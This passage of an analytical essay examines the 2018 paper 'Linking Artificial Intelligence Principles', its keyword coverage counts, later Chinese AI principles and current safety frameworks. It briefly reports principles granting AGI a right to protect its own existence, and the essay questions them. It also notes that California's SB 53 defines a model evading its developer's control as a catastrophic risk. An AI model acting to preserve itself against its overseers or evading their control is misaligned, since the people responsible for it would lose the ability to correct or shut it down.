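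A table in the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), which covers 21 guidelines, also counts against the idea that governments avoid accountability and companies avoid privacy. Hagendorff marks accountability as present in all three documents he classes as governmental, which come from a European Commission expert group, the Obama administration and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He marks privacy as present in the principles of Microsoft, Google and IBM. The marks are yes-or-no, so governments and companies could still differ in how often they mention each topic.

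His averages by sector are less useful because the groups are so small that moving one issuer can change the result. He found an average of 9.1 issues per industry document and 10.8 per scientific one, but he counted two editions of the IEEE's report as industry documents. Those editions have 14 and 18 issues, while the documents from Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and IBM have six each. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu had grouped the IEEE with academia and the non-profits.

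The other two reviews don't settle the matter. Jobin and colleagues made scattered remarks about issuers, for example that companies tend to propose technical routes to transparency while data protection offices and non-profits call for audits. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, a later study of how priorities differ between types of issuer, calls this part of their analysis "rather limited". Corrêa and colleagues built an online dashboard that lets users filter the 200 documents by institution and principle, so anyone could repeat the 2018 comparison with far more than four government documents. The sample wouldn't be entirely new, because one of the two lists Corrêa and colleagues started from was LAIP's collection, which by then held 90 documents.

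### Artificial general intelligence

Zeng and colleagues report that most of the proposals don't address AGI or ASI. Schiff and colleagues found much the same in their larger collection, where AGI and existential threats were among the six least-covered of the 25 topics. Most of the documents that discussed them called these concerns uncertain or unrealistic and not a current priority. A keyword search would have counted those documents as covering the topic.

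Hagendorff made a stronger claim in the preprint, calling it the most striking omission that none of the 21 guidelines mentioned "a malevolent AGI or existential threats". That is wrong, because three of them discuss such risks. The Asilomar principles call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" and for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. In its charter, OpenAI commits to the research needed to make AGI safe and worries about a late race to build it without time for precautions. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), with Zeng as lead drafter, encourage continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

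Hagendorff's rule against counting isolated mentions doesn't justify the claim, because he made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist of brief mentions. The Asilomar principles have 646 words and the charter has 441. One could argue that neither text describes a "malevolent" AGI, but his sentence also covers existential threats.

He dropped that sentence from the published version and argued that the omission "can be justified" because AGI was "purely speculative", a judgement that quickly became outdated. But he still referred to "the fact that artificial general intelligence is not discussed in the guidelines". The later version is therefore milder but still mistaken, and the more modest statement by Zeng, Lu and Huangfu that most proposals leave the subject out is more reliable.

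The paper's keywords may have missed some cases. The Asilomar principles have a group of items on longer-term issues, but none of the headings contains "AGI" or "superintelligence". "Superintelligence" appears only in the text of the last item, so the keyword would match only if the paper's data included that text.

A single document can also skew the averages for this topic. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term AGI 12 times, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026). If all 12 were counted, the ten industry proposals would average 1.2 mentions each, even if the other nine had none.

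### Positions that the counts miss

Zeng and colleagues also read the proposals for unusual views, and picked out four about the status of animals and machines.

The Montreal Declaration calls for AI to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", which it defines as "any being able to feel pleasure, pain, emotions; basically, to feel". "Well-being" is a keyword for the topic "humanity", so a principle that extends moral concern beyond human beings counts as a mention of humanity.

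The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) expects AI to follow the society's ethical guidelines, as its human members do, in order to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". That idea contains none of the hand-chosen keywords. The IEEE takes nearly the opposite view and wants to keep AI systems subordinate to people. In 2017, IBM emphasized using cognitive systems to augment human intelligence because it believed they "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", and neither "consciousness" nor "agency" is a keyword.

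These positions differ in substance. If IBM was right, Montreal's concern for sentient beings will never apply to machines, and JSAI's hope that AI might join society looks misplaced. If IBM was wrong, the IEEE's rule could one day mean permanently subordinating beings that can feel. Hagendorff found no discussion of machine consciousness in any of the guidelines he reviewed, which did not include this IBM document.

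Jobin and colleagues' human coders did notice some of these differences. They recorded "all sentient creatures" among the intended beneficiaries of AI, and a disagreement over whether AI should be accountable in a human-like way or whether only people can be responsible for what it does. In the 2018 paper, too, the authors found these differences by reading the texts.

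## The recommendations and what came of them

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu end *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* by urging people to combine the many sets of AI principles into one comprehensive framework instead of adopting any single set. They also suggest that future work pay more attention to safety, plan for AGI and superintelligence, and design for harmony between people and machines. Zeng later helped write several sets of principles that include parts of this advice, two of them within five months of the workshop.

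### One framework in place of many lists

The argument for a combined framework is that each list has gaps that others fill. A company that adopted only SAP's guidelines would have nothing on superintelligence, but could take that from the Asilomar principles. Zeng went further in slides for a November 2020 talk, writing that proposals "should not compete with each other" because they complete each other.

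This works as long as the lists differ only in what they leave out, but principles also conflict, even within one list. If a bank explains how its fraud-detection system works, the system becomes easier to check and also easier to fool. Transparency and security are both among the paper's ten topics, and a document that mentions both gets a higher score, but the bank still doesn't know how much to publish. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" gives no order of priority and no procedure for deciding, and the 84 documents reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence* also left it unclear how to resolve such conflicts.

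Combining lists makes this problem larger. Ten topics form 45 pairs, each of which could conflict in some situation, while 50 narrower topics would form 1,225. A framework needn't settle hard cases, and a long checklist is useful because it stops people from forgetting a subject, but a checklist is much less than a framework for governing AI. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" describes only links between principles on similar subjects. A relation such as "conflicts with" would have fitted easily into the platform's data format, and recording even a few dozen conflicts would have been a useful start.

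### Do the data support the three suggestions?

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu write in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* that government organisations have recognised the importance of safety but that "many of the AI companies have not taken this seriously". They offer little evidence for this criticism, the harshest in the paper. Their comparison of issuer groups discusses collaboration, security, privacy and accountability but gives no figures for safety, and they single out SAP, a company, for discussing safety extensively. They had also warned that low coverage of a topic may only reflect a different emphasis. They ask academia to do more about safety too, but their reasons concern only companies.

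The word counts measure what companies publish, so even a clear gap in them would not have shown how carefully companies test their products. The advice may still have been right because, as "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" points out, it is companies' products that directly expose the public to risk.

The suggestion to plan for AGI and ASI has better support, since most of the proposals did leave the subject out. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" argues that most principles should serve as long-term designs, and that early planning would let people prepare for the risks. But the omission justifies the advice only if AGI is likely enough to be worth planning for. The paper doesn't argue that it is, or describe what a plan would contain.

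The recommendation that principles should become more "harmonious" is a judgement about values, which no word count could establish. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu observe that existing proposals focus on beneficial, human-centred design and neglect how human society is changing. They want future principles to treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

The keywords could at best confirm the observation about existing proposals. "Beneficial", "human-centered" and "human-friendly" all count towards the topic "humanity", but no topic covers harmony or the interests of AI systems, so a proposal that supported either would not have scored higher for it. Even if all 27 proposals had turned out to be human-centred, their issuers may have been right. The suggestion also depends on the undefended assumption that future AI will be alive. It matches the outlook of HAIP, which Zeng wrote,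 and is better read as the lead author's own position than as a result of the study.

The advice on harmony may also conflict with the advice on safety. The safety keywords include "human control" and "under control". If an AI system were a living being with interests of its own, people would need to justify controlling it or switching it off, which they don't need to do with a machine.

### Principles that Zeng helped to write afterwards

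Zeng led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua University, Peking University and Zeng's own Institute of Automation endorsed them the same day. Seven of the 15 principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance.

The Beijing AI Principles come close to the broad coverage that the 2018 paper recommended. "Control Risks" covers the safety and controllability of AI systems, and "Long-term Planning" covers AGI and superintelligence. A search of the English text for the paper's keywords finds all ten topics, if "accountable" counts as accountability. But the principles are still mostly human-centred. "For Humanity" requires AI research to serve people and conform to human values, and "Harmony and Cooperation" is mainly about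 cooperation between disciplines, organisations and regions. Like the earlier lists, the Beijing AI Principles do not rank their 15 principles by priority.

About three weeks later, on 17 June, a national expert committee issued eight AI governance principles for China, which DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) translates in full. China's Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee earlier that year, according to *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020). The ministry had also funded the 2018 paper. Zeng has been a member of the committee since 2019, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*.

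The first of the eight principles, "Harmony and friendliness", promotes "human-machine harmony" but starts from the well-being of humanity. The last is a call for continued research into risks from "increasingly advanced AI". It doesn't use the term AGI, so the same keyword search finds nine of the ten topics in the translation. DigiChina several times writes "safety/security" or "safe/secure", presumably because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. The 2018 paper treats safety and security as separate topics, but a Chinese text may not distinguish them.

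It is uncertain whether the paper influenced either document. Zeng's part in them shows continuity in his own views, but neither text mentions the paper, and the ideas they share with it have other plausible sources. The Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter had already raised the risks of advanced AI, and "harmonious society" had been an official slogan in China in the 2000s, long before HAIP. The national principles were also the work of a committee, of which Zeng was only one member.

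The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (January 2023) sets out the harmonious outlook in full. Zeng directs the centre, and he and Lu were two of the three main drafters. The document describes today's AI as an "inanimate" computing system but states that AGI and superintelligence "have life". It gives no argument for this, although most of its 22 principles depend on it. An AI system that matched every human cognitive ability might be alive in some sense, but the document defines AGI only by its abilities.

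Several of the principles give AI systems protections that few of the 27 earlier proposals had considered. Under these principles, humans should respect the privacy of AGI and should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups for humanity's own benefit, except in the face of an extreme existential risk. AGI systems need to protect their own existence without endangering humans or other intelligent beings. Unlike the 2018 paper, the principles set some priorities. For example, humans should respect an AI system's privacy only if it poses no actual challenge to human safety, but the drafters do not specify who decides whether it does.

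The drafters are also optimistic about superintelligence, for a reason that seems weak. They argue that superintelligence would by definition exceed humans in every cognitive ability, so it would probably also far exceed them in empathy and altruism. But the definition guarantees only the ability to understand other people's feelings, not the wish to help them, and a skilled fraudster has that ability without the wish. The drafters also recommend building AI with progressively more empathy and altruism, which would hardly be necessary if those qualities came with intelligence.

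### How the platform grew and how others used it

The LAIP platform began with 27 proposals. By the end of October 2020 there were at least 76 worldwide, according to Zeng's slides, which cite the platform. He reported that none covered more than 70% of the "finer topics" that concerned him. In 2018, nearly half of the proposals had covered at least 80% of the ten broad topics. Coverage probably fell because the topics were narrower, not because the proposals were less thorough. The 76 presumably included the Beijing principles, which match all ten broad topics but would then have missed at least 30% of the finer ones.

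According to Younas, the platform held more than 100 frameworks by 2025. In June 2026 the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance still listed it on its *Projects* page, with the aim of "integrating, synthesizing, analyzing, and promoting" AI principles around the world. The listing doesn't show how often anyone updates the platform.

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu stressed that the proposals were incomplete, but some later readers used their work as evidence of agreement. Wu and colleagues describe a topic analysis, apparently the 2018 paper, in which researchers at the Beijing Academy examined more than 20 proposals. They say it identified five commonly mentioned subjects, which they describe as widely agreed upon across the world: security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. If safety was that common a theme, the paper's complaint about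 companies is harder to sustain, at least as a complaint about what they publish.

Younas found deep agreement across cultures in the platform's collection and takes this as support for a theory Younas calls "cultural co-genesis". It holds that shared ethical values emerge from exchanges between cultures, so no single culture has to supply them to the rest. Younas identifies ten recurring themes: fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability, human well-being, sustainability, collaboration, long-term responsibility and human dignity.

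Six of these have the same names as topics in the 2018 paper, and well-being and dignity were keywords for its topic "humanity". Younas interpreted the platform's keyword categories instead of counting mentions, so the results partly repeat headings that Zeng and his co-authors had chosen. A count could have shown, for instance, whether Chinese and European documents mention privacy equally often.

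The convergence is also limited to what should be discussed, so two governments could agree that fairness matters and still pass opposite laws. Younas accepts that fairness may mean equity in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third, and considers it enough that all of them recognise fairness as a question worth addressing together.

Younas notes that many frameworks now refer to or echo one another, and takes this as a sign of dialogue between cultures. Later issuers could equally have copied earlier ones, most of them from rich countries. In the sample for *Artificial Intelligence*, the United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had issued its own. Younas uses African and Indigenous traditions to explain the theory, but a collection with a similar balance would contain little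 direct evidence of what people in those traditions want from AI.

Younas, too, has worked with Zeng, Lu and Huangfu. Together with other colleagues, they published *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* in February 2025 (Zeng, Lu et al., 2025). Younas's reading of the platform may still be right, but it doesn't independently confirm the platform's categories.

### Safety frameworks since 2018

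The advice on safety and long-term planning has aged better than the evidence for it. The largest AI developers now publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. California's SB 53 has required these frameworks since 1 January 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must follow their published frameworks and must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control, in which a model evades its developer's control and contributes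 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The legislators credit a Californian expert group and the developers' voluntary practice rather than this paper.

Having a framework doesn't make a company safe. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies from B− to F on their safety frameworks. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. The institute also published the Asilomar principles, so it has long cared about such risks and may well be a strict judge. However, seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied largely on public information and a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer, so some of the low grades may partly reflect secrecy.
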